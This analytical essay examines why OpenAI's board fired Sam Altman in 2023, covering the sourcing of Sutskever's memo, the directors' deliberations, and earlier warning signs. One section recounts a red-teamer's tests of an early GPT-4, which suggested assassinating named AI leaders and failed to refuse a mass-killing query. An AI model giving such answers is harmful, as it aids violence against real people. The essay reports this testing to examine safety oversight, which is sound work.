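The Y Combinator claim was the weakest. Sutskever wrote to the directors that the firm had pushed Altman out for creating chaos and pitting people against each other. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, but he never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, said in 2024 that the firm had not fired Altman but had asked him to choose between running it and running OpenAI. Graham is a friend of Altman's, so his account does not settle the matter, but it shows that the claim was worth checking.

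Sutskever also wrote that Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Murati had told him this, and he testified that he "fully believed" what she told him. He had worked with Brockman for almost eight years but did not ask him about it, testifying that it "didn't occur to me."

Sutskever did not speak to Jason Kwon about the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo. He testified that he didn't know whether the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed the model, though Murati had made sure it did. In 2023 he thought he knew whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, but by 2025 he realised he had only heard about Altman's position from someone else.

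Sutskever's first-hand evidence was strongest on Altman's dealings with Pachocki. He testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run", and he considered this lying. According to Zvi's summary of Hagey, Altman promised both men that they could direct OpenAI's research, and months of productive work were lost to the confusion. Unless Altman made both promises in front of him, Sutskever heard only one of them himself. Altman may also have given both men vague encouragement that left each believing he had the job.

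Before leaving to found Anthropic, Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. In his memo, Sutskever criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. In 2025 Sutskever said he did not know precisely what the conditions had been, though he thought Altman should have refused them outright. This part of the memo is about Altman's indecision and does little to support a charge of lying.

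The independent directors could easily have overestimated how much support each charge had. They had heard complaints from Murati and then received 52 pages from Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. But Murati was the only source for several of the charges, because Sutskever was repeating what she had told him. If she had misunderstood Kwon, for instance, Sutskever would have passed on the same mistake.

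The memo's conclusions could still be right even though its sourcing was poor. A screenshot of Altman's own words is equally good evidence whoever forwards it. Murati later confirmed some of the main charges under oath, including that Altman had undermined her and set executives against each other.

Sutskever had named three people at OpenAI who could have checked some of the memo's claims. He suggested that the directors talk to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and he listed Peter Welinder as a witness. This suggests he did not expect the directors to rely on the memo alone. But he never discussed these suggestions with them, and he did not know whether they had contacted McGrew or Ryder. As far as he knew, nobody on the board had spoken to Welinder.

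Sutskever told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He now thought second-hand knowledge could be very useful, but was "an invitation for further investigation". This was a significant concession from the memo's writer, but it was about his method. When Eddy asked whether he had learned new facts that changed his view, he said no.

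When he testified, Sutskever held a stake in OpenAI that Reuters reported was worth about $7 billion by May 2026. According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, a WIRED article, Musk's lawyers asked to treat him as a hostile witness because of the stake, which would have let them ask him leading questions. Gonzalez Rogers refused but gave both sides extra leeway. The stake makes his criticism of Altman more believable, because he would lose money if the criticism damaged the company. His admissions about the memo helped OpenAI but made him look careless, so he had a reason not to volunteer them.

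Altman did not accept Sutskever's description of him. At the trial, he was asked whether he always told the truth and said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", Lopatto and Field reported. When asked about what Sutskever and Murati had said about him, he spoke very softly and seemed confused and hurt.

### Why he supported removing Toner

In the same autumn, Sutskever said he supported removing Toner, one of the directors he was working with. He testified that he had discussed her future on the board "at least, with Sam", and that "at least at one point, I expressed support". He probably meant that he told Altman he agreed with him.

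Sutskever may have sincerely wanted both Altman and Toner, one of Altman's critics, to leave. He thought Toner's paper was close to obviously inappropriate. Her departure would not have prevented Altman's removal, because the other three directors who supported it would still have had enough votes.

Altman allegedly said that McCauley wanted Toner to leave, which may also have influenced Sutskever. If he believed it, agreeing that Toner should leave would have seemed less drastic. Learning later that the claim was untrue would have confirmed his worst opinion of Altman.

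Alternatively, Sutskever may have given an agreeable, noncommittal answer to protect himself. By Toner's account, the directors were already discussing whether to fire Altman in late October, when Altman was trying to remove her, so Sutskever had probably approached her by then. If he had defended her, Altman would have wondered why and might have started asking questions.

Sutskever did not say which of these explanations was right, and he said he had forgotten the specifics of the discussion. The word "expressed" fits the last explanation slightly better, but a single verb in a seven-hour deposition is weak evidence. If he was hiding his real view, he was telling a colleague what that colleague wanted to hear, which is similar to what he accused Altman of in the memo. He could answer that he was protecting a confidential board discussion about a chief executive he did not trust. Altman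 could have offered much the same defence, since he thought he was protecting OpenAI from Toner.

### Why he wanted Altman gone

The popular explanation in 2023 was that Sutskever feared Altman was developing AI recklessly. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who supervised Sutskever's doctorate, still believed something like this when Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that people interested in safety, like Sutskever, wanted to spend significant resources on it, and that people interested in profits, like Altman, did not. Hinton knew Sutskever well but did not work at OpenAI.

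Some evidence from closer to the events supports him. Sutskever told three directors that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI", according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. The Slashdot piece summarises an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. At the trial, Sutskever testified that Altman's behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely among such goals.

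Both remarks were about Altman's character and conduct, and he did not mention a dangerous model or a missing safety test. The same is true of the memo. Its section on GPT-4 Turbo concerns a safety review, but Sutskever objected that Altman had misreported a lawyer's advice. In the deposition, he described no complaint about the computing power that OpenAI had promised his own safety team, which would have been an obvious grievance if his main concern had been money for safety research.

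Sutskever did not always favor caution. In a 2022 message to Murati and others about the competitor Stability AI, he worried that OpenAI's open-source plans were not "going far enough to really hurt stability", Heath reported. Murati objected to rushing out a model to compete.

Rivalry with Pachocki explains the timing better. The reports of Sutskever's reduced responsibilities and of Pachocki's promotion both date from the period when Sutskever went to the directors. The Pachocki episode begins on page 21 of the memo, and the next section that Eddy raised begins on page 37, so the episode may have taken up more space than any other. Zvi writes that Sutskever started looking to replace Altman when Altman made the conflicting promises to him and Pachocki.

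But if Sutskever was considering Altman's removal by November 2022, a promotion in October 2023 can't have been the original cause. Either Altman made his promises long before the promotion, or Sutskever already had doubts and the dispute made them worse. He also didn't seem to hold a lasting grudge against Pachocki, whose research leadership he publicly praised when he left OpenAI in May 2024.

In the same message he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman, Brockman and Murati. Taken literally, this contradicts nearly everything he had told the directors six months before. People tend to be polite when they leave a company in which they own billions of dollars of shares, so the message is poor evidence of what he thought of Altman in 2023, or even in 2024.

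Sutskever is unlikely to have acted for money. He held about $4 billion in vested equity when the board fired Altman, according to Heath, and would have gained nothing from a crisis. But he testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about the firing, so he may not have realised how much he was risking, and his stake is not proof that he was sincere. After seeing the reaction, he changed sides within three days of the announcement. He testified that he did so because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

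Distrust of Altman is the motive that fits most of the record. Sutskever had told Altman in writing in 2017 that he did not fully trust him, and the memo opened by accusing Altman of lying. The grievance Sutskever knew best from his own experience was that Altman made contradictory promises. Murati's screenshots would have persuaded him that Altman treated other people the same way, which may be why he checked so little of what she told him. His concern about AGI made the distrust more serious, because he expected whoever ran OpenAI to have enormous power. The dispute over Pachocki probably helps explain why he finally went to Toner that autumn, even though he had already had the votes over the summer.

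## The directors' secret deliberations up to 16 November

The four directors who removed Altman reached their decision over about seven weeks in the autumn of 2023. They drew on Sutskever's memo, Murati's screenshots, their own dealings with Altman and advice from lawyers. They did not ask Altman or Brockman for an explanation, and they told almost nobody about their plan until they had signed the document.

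### From the first approach to the signatures

Toner says the deliberations began when Sutskever approached her, which Hagey dates to late September. According to Al-Sibai's summary of Hagey's account, Sutskever, who rarely called Toner, pointed her towards Murati.

Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Sutskever appealed to the board after OpenAI reduced his responsibilities in October, which implies a later date. Both accounts could be right if he spoke to directors more than once. But if Hagey's date is correct, neither the reduction nor Toner's October paper can have prompted the first call.

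| Date in 2023 | What happened | How firm the date is |
|---|---|---|
| Late September | Sutskever contacts Toner | Disputed, since Bloomberg's report points to October |
| October | Two executives tell directors that Altman should not lead OpenAI to AGI | Toner's recollection in 2024 |
| Late October | Directors seriously discuss firing Altman, who is trying to remove Toner | Toner's recollection in 2024 |
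| Before 16 November | Independent directors ask Sutskever for screenshots, and he sends the memo | Sutskever could not remember when they asked |
| 16 November | Four directors sign the document, and Murati learns of the decision that night | Firm for the signatures; Brockman's account for Murati |

According to a CNN report of the trial, which Wang reproduces, Sutskever gathered evidence for "months". But his deposition suggests that the directors asked for screenshots only after he had approached Toner, in which case he had at most seven weeks to gather it.

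The four directors talked for weeks, partly in what Hagey's article (quoted by Zvi) called "secret video meetings". Few of these conversations have known dates, so it is unclear how often the directors met. Toner's recollection suggests that they seriously discussed dismissing Altman for two or three weeks before they signed.

### What they checked

When Musk's lawyer questioned McCauley in her deposition, she agreed that six things had contributed to the decision, according to Heath. They were the failed search for new directors, the GPT-4 approvals, the test in India, the release of ChatGPT, Altman's alleged remark that she wanted Toner to leave, and his account of the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo.

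Only the last of these depended mainly on Murati's screenshots. The directors knew about the other five from their own experience, paperwork or another employee. The weak sourcing of the Sutskever memo therefore hurt their case less than it might seem. However, the lawyer chose the six items, and McCauley may have given some much more weight than others.

The screenshots also gave the directors written evidence about GPT-4 Turbo rather than hearsay. In one Slack message, Jason Kwon told Murati he was confused about where Altman had got his impression of the legal advice. The message supports Murati's account but doesn't show whether Altman had lied or misunderstood.

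The directors did much less to check the complaints about how Altman treated his staff. According to Robertson and colleagues' account of Toner's deposition, the board did not pull Altman's or Brockman's personnel files. Sutskever's material included some human-resources documents, but he had chosen them to support his argument. A full file might have contained complaints he did not know about, or favourable reviews he had no reason to include.

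Secrecy made checking harder, because any employee the directors approached could have told Altman. But Sutskever testified that it had not occurred to him to speak to the people his memo named. So at least some of the gaps in the evidence came from inexperience or carelessness, and the directors could have filled them at modest risk, for instance by speaking to one or two of the colleagues Sutskever had suggested.

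### Why they did not warn Altman

The Decoder reported that the four directors agreed the removal had to be quick and take Altman by surprise, because they expected him to do everything he could to prevent it. Sutskever testified that he kept the memo from Altman for the same reason. In her 2024 interview on The TED AI Show, Toner said the directors had told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers.

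Altman could not have outvoted the directors, but he needed to persuade only one of them, and his co-founder Sutskever was an obvious person to try. He could also have appealed to employees and investors before the directors had decided anything, forcing them to fire him during a public fight or back down.

Later events suggest that the fear was realistic. Sutskever changed sides within three days of the announcement, when most of the staff were threatening to leave. But his reversal is also an argument against relying on surprise, since secrecy only postponed the problem if one of the four could not withstand the reaction to a decision he had wanted for a year.

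The directors had some evidence that milder measures would fail if they relied on Altman to carry them out. In April 2023, when he tried to get D'Angelo off the board, Toner persuaded him to talk to D'Angelo first about how he communicated with OpenAI's staff. She testified that Altman either never had that conversation or used it only to complain that D'Angelo's product, Poe, ran on Anthropic's models.

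The Startup Fund is a partial counterexample. According to Toner's deposition, some founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked, and he then emailed the board, including Altman, about it. In the exchange that followed, the directors learned that Altman owned the fund. They should not have had to ask, but asking openly did eventually get them the answer. They could have asked Altman about GPT-4 Turbo in the same way without mentioning dismissal, although the question might have exposed Murati as their source.

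### New directors, an inquiry and Microsoft

Choosing new directors first would have spread responsibility for the decision and might have added someone with more board experience. The directors had already spent months trying. Heath reports that OpenAI considered the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. They may be the four candidates The New York Times mentioned without naming in 2023, but the matching number does not prove it.

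Toner agreed under oath that Altman had been stalling, and said he had contributed "significantly" to the deadlock over adding a safety specialist. She recalled that he generally proposed people with "more of a commercial startup background". Her testimony strengthens the case that Altman was partly responsible for the empty seats, though it was reasonable to want people with a commercial background on the board of a fast-growing company.

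Altman's suggestions included Bret Taylor, who became the board's chairman after the firing. McCauley testified that D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor during the earlier search. She recalled that Taylor had mentioned his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict, and she doubted that he could be impartial. The directors later accepted him anyway, when they had far less bargaining power.

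Waiting also carried a risk that the board would change in Altman's favour. Toner testified that Altman expected Will Hurd to return as a director and suggested personally contributing several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's political campaign. She, McCauley and D'Angelo objected that this seemed "very inappropriate", and Altman did not go ahead. Toner took the proposal as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence". Altman told the directors about the idea, so it showed poor judgement about conflicts of interest more than concealment.

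If Hurd had returned, the four directors would still have been a majority of seven and could have removed Altman. But if Hurd and Sutskever had both sided with Altman and Brockman, those four could have removed any independent director. The independent directors had learned only that autumn that Sutskever was on their side, and could not be sure he would stay there.

The weakest part of the case against Altman was that nobody had tested the executives' accounts. An outside inquiry would have tested them, but the later WilmerHale investigation took months. Even a much smaller inquiry would have needed company records and interviews with staff, so Altman would almost certainly have learned of it within days.

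The directors could have put Altman on leave and investigated afterwards. They had the votes to remove him and Brockman from the board by written consent, and could then have hired investigators and heard his side while he had no vote. This would have been fairer to him and easier to explain to employees. He could still have rallied support from home, as he did after the firing, but the directors would have been defending an investigation instead of a final decision. Nothing in the testimony suggests that they seriously considered putting him on leave. During negotiations over Altman's return, the departing directors demanded an independent investigation as a condition of giving up their seats.

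Toner also confirmed in her deposition that the board sought no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers. There was a principled reason not to ask them, since OpenAI had designed its structure so that investors would not decide such matters, and Microsoft had an interest in keeping an executive who had delivered so much commercial growth.

The directors could have told Microsoft without asking its permission. The company learned of the firing only moments before it happened. A call to Satya Nadella on Thursday night, after the directors had signed, would have given him little time to stop them but some time to prepare his response. Nadella might have phoned Altman at once, giving him a night's warning. But the directors probably overvalued those few hours of surprise, given how much they needed Microsoft to keep supplying computing power the following week.

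### What to do about Brockman

Brockman chaired the board and was close to Altman, so including him in the discussions would probably have ended their secrecy.

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever have all confirmed that when Altman became chief executive, he agreed to step down if the other two ever asked him to. Brockman has described this as an informal promise. Sutskever could have tried to persuade Brockman to join him in asking Altman to resign, which would have spared the company a public dismissal. But Sutskever's memo criticised Brockman, who had recently taken Altman's side against D'Angelo, and a refusal would have revealed the plan.

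The directors chose to take away Brockman's seat on the board. Fortune (2023) reported that he also lost the title of chairman but that the board planned to keep him on staff. OpenAI announced that he would report to the chief executive, who was Murati for the time being. This would have addressed one of her main complaints, because Brockman could no longer go over her head to Altman or vote on who ran the company.

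The plan also depended on Brockman accepting a demotion from directors who had just fired his closest colleague without hearing from either man. He resigned within hours. The directors had treated his removal from the board as a governance matter, but it gave employees a second popular leader to support.

### Choosing Murati

Murati was an obvious choice for interim chief executive. She ran OpenAI's research, product and safety work and knew Microsoft's executives. The announcement called her "exceptionally qualified". Appointing her would have suggested that OpenAI's work could continue much as before. An outsider would have needed weeks to learn the business.

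The directors had another reason to expect Murati's support. She had given them some of their most damaging evidence, and Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her. But neither fact showed that she would agree to take Altman's job the next day.

Brockman posted on the evening of the firing that Murati found out on the night of 16 November and that the rest of the management team learned only after Altman had. The directors therefore told her after they had chosen her, or at best shortly before the document became final, and she had no real chance to influence the decision or set conditions for serving.

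Zvi, summarising Hagey, writes that the directors did not tell Murati why they had fired Altman when they asked her to take over. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* also says they were reluctant to give their reasons. They may have thought she already knew, since Sutskever had probably shown her the finished memo and most of its screenshots were hers. But she may not have known about the directors' own grievances, such as the Startup Fund or the GPT-4 approvals, and she could not tell which of her complaints they had relied on.

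Protecting Murati's identity as a source was a good reason for the directors to say little in public, but as Zvi points out, it does not explain why they would not tell her their reasons for firing Altman.

The directors eventually explained their decision to Murati, who wrote in a text to Altman early on Monday 20 November, quoted by Field, that they had "walked me through all the reasons". By then she was working to bring him back, and they were replacing her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. An explanation on Thursday 16 November might not have persuaded her, but the directors would have learned whether she would defend the decision and had time to prepare if she refused.

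Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive", and did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati did not understand, perhaps willfully, that she was pivotal to legitimising it. Toner was partly right, because employees would have taken the firing more seriously if they had known that their chief technology officer had supplied evidence for it. But Murati had never promised the directors that she would say so, and it was unreasonable for them to plan as if she had.

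### The signed document

Field reports that on 16 November Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document ending Altman's employment with OpenAI and naming Murati interim chief executive. Unless the document set a later date, Altman had already lost his job when Sutskever invited him to Friday's video call.

Under the 2016 bylaws, four signatures were enough to remove a director but not the chief executive. If those rules still applied, the document was valid only if the four had already removed Altman and Brockman from the board, either in an earlier document or in an earlier clause of the same one. Field writes that the four signed "unanimously". She may mean only that all four agreed, but the word would also fit a decision by the whole board if they had removed the other two first.

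*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a vote on the same day. The directors may have agreed on a call and then signed, in which case the signatures made the decision legally binding. A vote at a formal meeting would have required notifying Altman and Brockman, which the four wanted to avoid.

### Criticism of the process

Sutskever complained that an inexperienced board rushed the process, though he was one of the four directors involved. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him about Toner and McCauley, Sutskever said they attended board meetings in person only occasionally and that he found it hard to judge how well they knew the company's operations.

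His criticism is fair, but it also applies to him. He had been a director longer than any of the other three, had told them that dismissal was appropriate, and had written the document whose claims nobody checked. At the trial, Wang reported, he called the removal a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate long pass. This suggests he saw it as a gamble, although he had expected employees to be largely indifferent.

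According to Robertson and colleagues, Murati testified that the board was not transparent and "had not followed a process that could be trusted." She had helped to start that process, but she was right about the lack of transparency, which she had experienced herself.

Altman told the jury that his removal was an "incredible betrayal" and "very painful", and he criticised how the board had handled it. He had an obvious interest in shifting attention from the accusations to the procedure, but his complaint was reasonable. The directors took away his job and Brockman's seat without letting either man answer the charges, which came partly from second-hand accounts. A single conversation with Kwon or Brad Lightcap might have changed how the directors saw some of them.

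Toner argued that any hint of the directors' intentions would have let Altman stop them before they reached a decision, and McCauley's testimony about Altman's resistance to oversight supports that fear. If the directors were right, questioning him first would have meant giving up the power to fire him. Their case against him also rested on many small episodes, which are harder to prove quickly than a single theft or fraud.

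This is a good defence of keeping the plan from Altman until the four had signed, but it does not justify how little they had prepared for the next day. Zvi thinks they were right to fire Altman but calls the execution "botched" and singles out their failure to disclose information in time. The directors kept the public statement short on legal advice, but they could still have written a fuller account for Murati, the senior staff and Microsoft in the weeks before 16 November, without telling anyone else, and begun using it that night.

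## Which warning signs were visible, and to whom

Most signs of trouble at OpenAI before November 2023 were visible only to its directors and senior staff. Outsiders could follow the departures from the board and read Toner's paper. They also knew that a group of researchers had left to found Anthropic and that Altman no longer ran the startup investor Y Combinator, but not that people had complained about Altman before both events.

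| Sign | Date | Who could see it then | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman leaves Y Combinator after partners complain about him | 2018–2019 | Y Combinator's partners | His exit in 2019; the complaints from November 2023 |
| Researchers who later found Anthropic reportedly ask the board to push Altman out | 2020 or 2021 | Directors and some executives | November 2023 |
| Murati puts her complaints about Altman's management in writing | September 2022 | Murati and, apparently, Altman | 2026 |
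| A director has not tried GPT-4 | Autumn 2022 | The director and the tester who spoke to her | November 2023 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT without warning the board | November 2022 | Directors | May 2024 |
| Altman tells the board of three GPT-4 approvals when there was one | Winter 2022 | Toner, once she had checked | 2025 |
| Three directors leave and nobody replaces them | By July 2023 | Anyone following the company | At the time; the deadlock in November 2023 |
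| Altman suggests that D'Angelo leave the board | April 2023 | Directors | 2026 |
| Directors discover problems with the Startup Fund, then that Altman owns it | From summer 2023 | Directors | 2024 |
| Altman tries to remove Toner after her paper appears | October 2023 | Directors and some executives | The paper at once; the attempt in November 2023 |
| Murati and Sutskever complain to directors about Altman | Autumn 2023 | The independent directors | From November 2023, in stages |

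### Nathan Labenz and the director who had not tried GPT-4

In August 2022, seven months before GPT-4's public release, OpenAI offered some customers a private preview of the model. One was Nathan Labenz, whose company, Waymark, used OpenAI's models. GPT-4 struck him so much that he asked to join the red team, a group of outsiders who looked for dangerous behaviour in the model. He described what followed in his essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023), written within days of the firing.

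Labenz tested the model unpaid for two months, working 80 hours a week. The red team had about 30 members, but only half participated much, and OpenAI gave them little guidance. The early model did whatever users asked. When Labenz posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI later supplied a version that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests, but it failed to refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

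He still supported releasing GPT-4, because he expected it to do much more good than harm, but he worried that OpenAI would not be able to control the next generation of models. He asked OpenAI's staff whether GPT-4 had to meet any set conditions before release, and what would happen if later models proved uncontrollable, but they would not tell him. Friends who worked on AI safety then suggested that he talk to the board.

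The director Labenz approached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was powerful, but she had never used it, though she was confident she could get access if she wanted. Labenz had been using it as a customer for more than two months. He does not name the director, but he once refers to her as "her", and the women on the board that autumn were Toner, McCauley and Zilis.

Another tester told OpenAI about Labenz's conversations, and the company removed him from the red team for talking to outsiders. When the director looked into his concerns, OpenAI's staff told her not to trust him. She thanked him for the feedback and wrote that she would handle the matter internally.

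OpenAI had a reasonable case for removing Labenz, since he had discussed an unreleased product with friends outside the company. But his indiscretion didn't affect whether the model was safe, and the director seems to have relied on the people he was complaining about when deciding whether to listen to him. Labenz is the only source for this story, and he wrote it down about a year later. He does not report what the director did after their exchange, so she may have pursued his concerns without him.

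Labenz thought a director of OpenAI had no excuse for not trying GPT-4, but also that Altman might have failed to make clear how much attention it deserved. The episode is better evidence of how little a director could know about OpenAI's most important product than of dishonesty by Altman. Labenz doubted that the episode had led to the firing.

Labenz had also become less worried by then. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5, and its safety controls worked far better than those he had tested. In his essay he praised the company's "impressive balance" between spreading its technology and investing in safety. He had discussed his tests on a podcast, *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, but he kept the story about the director to himself until the week of the firing. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that later rebroadcast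 his account, he released it as a podcast on 22 November.

### The researchers who left to found Anthropic

Before the firing, most people understood the Anthropic split as a disagreement about safety and money. New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023), a long profile published eight weeks before Altman's dismissal, mentioned that some employees had quit over "mission creep" after OpenAI created its for-profit company and took Microsoft's first billion dollars. It added that the change had upset surprisingly few people. Its readers would have had no reason to think anyone had asked the board to remove Altman.

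That claim appeared in The New York Times four days after OpenAI announced the firing. The passage Willison quoted compares the researchers' frustration with Sutskever's and dates their attempt to 2021. The date is slightly odd, because a later Wall Street Journal investigation found that Dario and Daniela Amodei and about a dozen colleagues had left by late 2020. Either the attempt came earlier than the Times reported or some of the group approached the board after leaving.

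The Journal's account, summarised by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, mostly describes personal conflict. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, kept Brockman off the company's main language-model project, and Daniela Amodei, who co-led the project, offered to step down rather than accept him on it. In March 2020, Altman asked the executives to review one another. Brockman wrote that Daniela had abused her power to create bureaucracy, and Altman, who had read the review beforehand, called it "tough but fair". She answered it point by point, and the argument became so bitter that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

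In another incident, Altman met with the Amodeis and accused them of plotting against him by encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback. A third executive joined the meeting and denied knowing anything about this. Altman then denied having made the accusation, and the Amodeis started shouting at him.

The quarrels over Brockman were ordinary fights about credit and control. The argument about the board is more interesting because it resembles what Murati said about GPT-4 Turbo three years later. Both times, a colleague asked a third person about something Altman had said, and that person did not support it. But Hvylya's article summarizes another publication's reporting, and the Amodeis now run OpenAI's main competitor, so there is reason not to rely too heavily on the resemblance.

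If the Times is right, D'Angelo and McCauley had heard serious complaints about Altman at least two years before they heard Murati's. Toner joined the board too late to see the disputes of 2020 herself.

### Altman's exit from Y Combinator

Y Combinator announced in May 2019 that Geoff Ralston would replace Altman as president. The usual explanation was that Altman wanted to focus on OpenAI, and a New York Magazine profile still gave that reason in September 2023.

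A few public clues suggested that Altman's exit from Y Combinator had been untidy. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described them in an April 2026 New Yorker article, which Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) discusses. Y Combinator announced that Altman was "transitioning to Chairman". A few months later, it edited the announcement to read that he had stepped away from any formal position, and then deleted that phrase too. A filing with America's financial regulator nevertheless listed him as chairman in 2021. Altman said he did not know about the filing until much later.

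Anyone could have found these documents, but they would have looked like clerical mistakes. Even Y Combinator's explanation did not match them. Its director of communications told Newcomer, a technology newsletter, that a plan for Altman to become an adviser "never moved forward".

The accusations about Altman's departure from Y Combinator came out only after OpenAI's board fired him. A source told Newcomer that Y Combinator had asked Altman to leave because he was away too much. The Washington Post then reported, citing three people, that Paul Graham, the firm's co-founder, had flown in from the United Kingdom to dismiss him. Al-Sibai, in *It Is Happening Again*, noted that earlier reports had said only that Altman "stepped down".

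Farrow and Marantz gave a more serious reason for Altman's departure from Y Combinator. They reported that several partners had complained to Graham about Altman's behaviour by 2018, and that Graham once told colleagues "Sam had been lying to us all the time". In public, Graham has maintained that he only asked Altman to choose between two jobs. He told the magazine that he and his colleagues had no legal power to fire anyone and could only apply moral pressure. Altman denies that Y Combinator fired him or that he resisted leaving.

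Altman's exit from Y Combinator would have told OpenAI's directors little if he had only neglected one of his two jobs, a common problem with part-time presidents. But if his partners removed him because they did not trust him, the directors would have wanted to know before relying on his word. Sutskever's memo gave them a third-hand version of the story. By May 2024, when she could also rely on press reports, Toner was citing the exit as evidence that this "isn't a new problem for Sam", according to techyes' *Openai helen toner explains why sam altman was fired*, a copy of an article from The Verge.

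### What people wrote before the firing

Before 17 November 2023, nobody appears to have published a prediction that OpenAI's board would fire Altman or a warning that its empty seats could cause a crisis.

The nearest thing to a forecast came on 13 November, four days before the firing. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that OpenAI's structure could lead to a "big dispute" with Microsoft if the company was sincere about its nonprofit mission. Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023) is a copy of the article. Casey compared OpenAI with the Hershey Trust, a charity that controls a chocolate company. He said that such nonprofits wholly own their businesses, so no outside investor can object when the mission costs money. Microsoft could object, and Casey doubted that it would have agreed to a deal in which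 nobody owed it any duties.

Casey was right that the structure could set the nonprofit against its largest investor. But he expected them to disagree over profits or AGI, not over whether the directors could trust their chief executive. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer quoted in the same article, said the rule that most directors should hold no equity was a safeguard.

Other observers that month praised or mocked the board. On 10 November Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, asked the audience at a conference in Paris whether they would rather get their technology from a nonprofit or from a company "entirely controlled by one human being", meaning Meta. The Economist quoted the remark after the firing, by which time it looked misjudged. Gizmodo's *Magic Intelligence in the Sky* mocked the directors' ties to effective altruism and OpenAI's insistence that none of them belonged to the movement. The article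 was sceptical about AGI but did not suggest that the directors might act against Altman.

Karnofsky, who had left OpenAI's board the previous autumn, published a more general warning, *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, in June 2022. He did not mention OpenAI, and wrote that anything that seemed to be about one organisation applied to at least three. He argued that nonprofit directors have "great power, low engagement, unclear responsibility, and ~zero accountability". They can fire the chief executive by majority vote, but they spend only a few hours a year on the job, often know almost nothing about the organisation, and answer only to one another. A few months later, Labenz met an OpenAI director who fitted this description fairly well.

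Several of Karnofsky's recommendations would have helped OpenAI. He wanted few employees on a board, and a lead independent director if an employee was the chair. By late 2023, half of OpenAI's directors were employees, including the chairman. He also suggested regular reviews of the chief executive, board sessions without staff, and a director whose job was to talk to employees in confidence. Above all, he thought the board should control its own membership, because a chief executive who chose the directors would be choosing his own supervisors.

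Karnofsky also quoted a framework from Reid Hoffman, then still an OpenAI director. Under a "green light", the board advises and the chief executive decides. Under a "red light", the board looks for a new chief executive, with or without the current one's knowledge. Hoffman thought inexperienced directors got stuck on a "yellow light", doubting the chief executive without deciding anything. He wanted them to agree on how long the doubt could last and what would end it. OpenAI's directors had doubts about Altman for most of 2023 but seem never to have set such terms.

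Even so, Karnofsky mainly feared that directors would fail to act when they should, so someone who took his essay as a guide to OpenAI would probably have expected the board to leave Altman alone.

New York Magazine also reported that almost everybody its writer spoke to in the technology industry wanted anonymity "for fear of Altman's power". This fear may help explain why so few of the complaints in the table became public before he lost his job. It does not show that he had ever punished a critic, since people often prefer not to criticise a powerful investor by name.

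Claims that the firing had been foreseeable began the next day. Loeber, writing on 18 November, called it "almost predictable" given the shrinking board and the directors' conflicts of interest, although he admitted that the changes had not caused much concern when they happened. On 19 November a commenter in the online discussion *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (2023) wrote that this kind of failure "feels very predictable" and claimed to have raised similar concerns for a while. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. The facts Loeber relied on had been public since July, but he drew his conclusion only after the firing.

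### Ordinary signs and unusual ones

Fast-growing companies often have empty board seats, feuding founders and directors with conflicts of interest, and they rarely fire the chief executive as a result. Suppose, for illustration, that such a company has a 2% chance of firing its chief executive in a given year, and that companies about to do so are twice as likely as others to have several empty seats. Somebody who noticed the empty seats should then have raised their estimate only to about 4%. The vacancies at OpenAI might even have seemed reassuring for Altman, because an outsider would have guessed that the three employee directors would stick together and block anything the other three wanted.

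If an insider knew of five weak, independent signs that each doubled the odds, the same 2% would become about 40%. The signs at OpenAI were not independent, so the true figure would have been lower.

ChatGPT's unannounced release was also fairly ordinary, given how little OpenAI expected of it. The GPT-4 approvals were unusual because, although chief executives often tell their boards too little, a director rarely checks a specific statement about safety and finds that the paperwork contradicts it. It was also unusual for a chief executive to own a venture fund carrying the company's name without his directors knowing. Either discovery alone would have justified a closer look at Altman, though neither would have made his dismissal likely.

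Altman's attempts to remove D'Angelo and then Toner looked worse together than separately, and the older complaints about him gained even more weight when combined. The partners at Y Combinator, the Amodeis and Murati had each worked closely with Altman at different times, and each reportedly came to distrust him. One unhappy colleague may have a grudge, but similar complaints from three groups are harder to dismiss. Their judgments were not entirely independent, because Murati knew the Y Combinator story from Brad Lightcap, and people who have heard that a man misleads his colleagues are quicker to notice it themselves.

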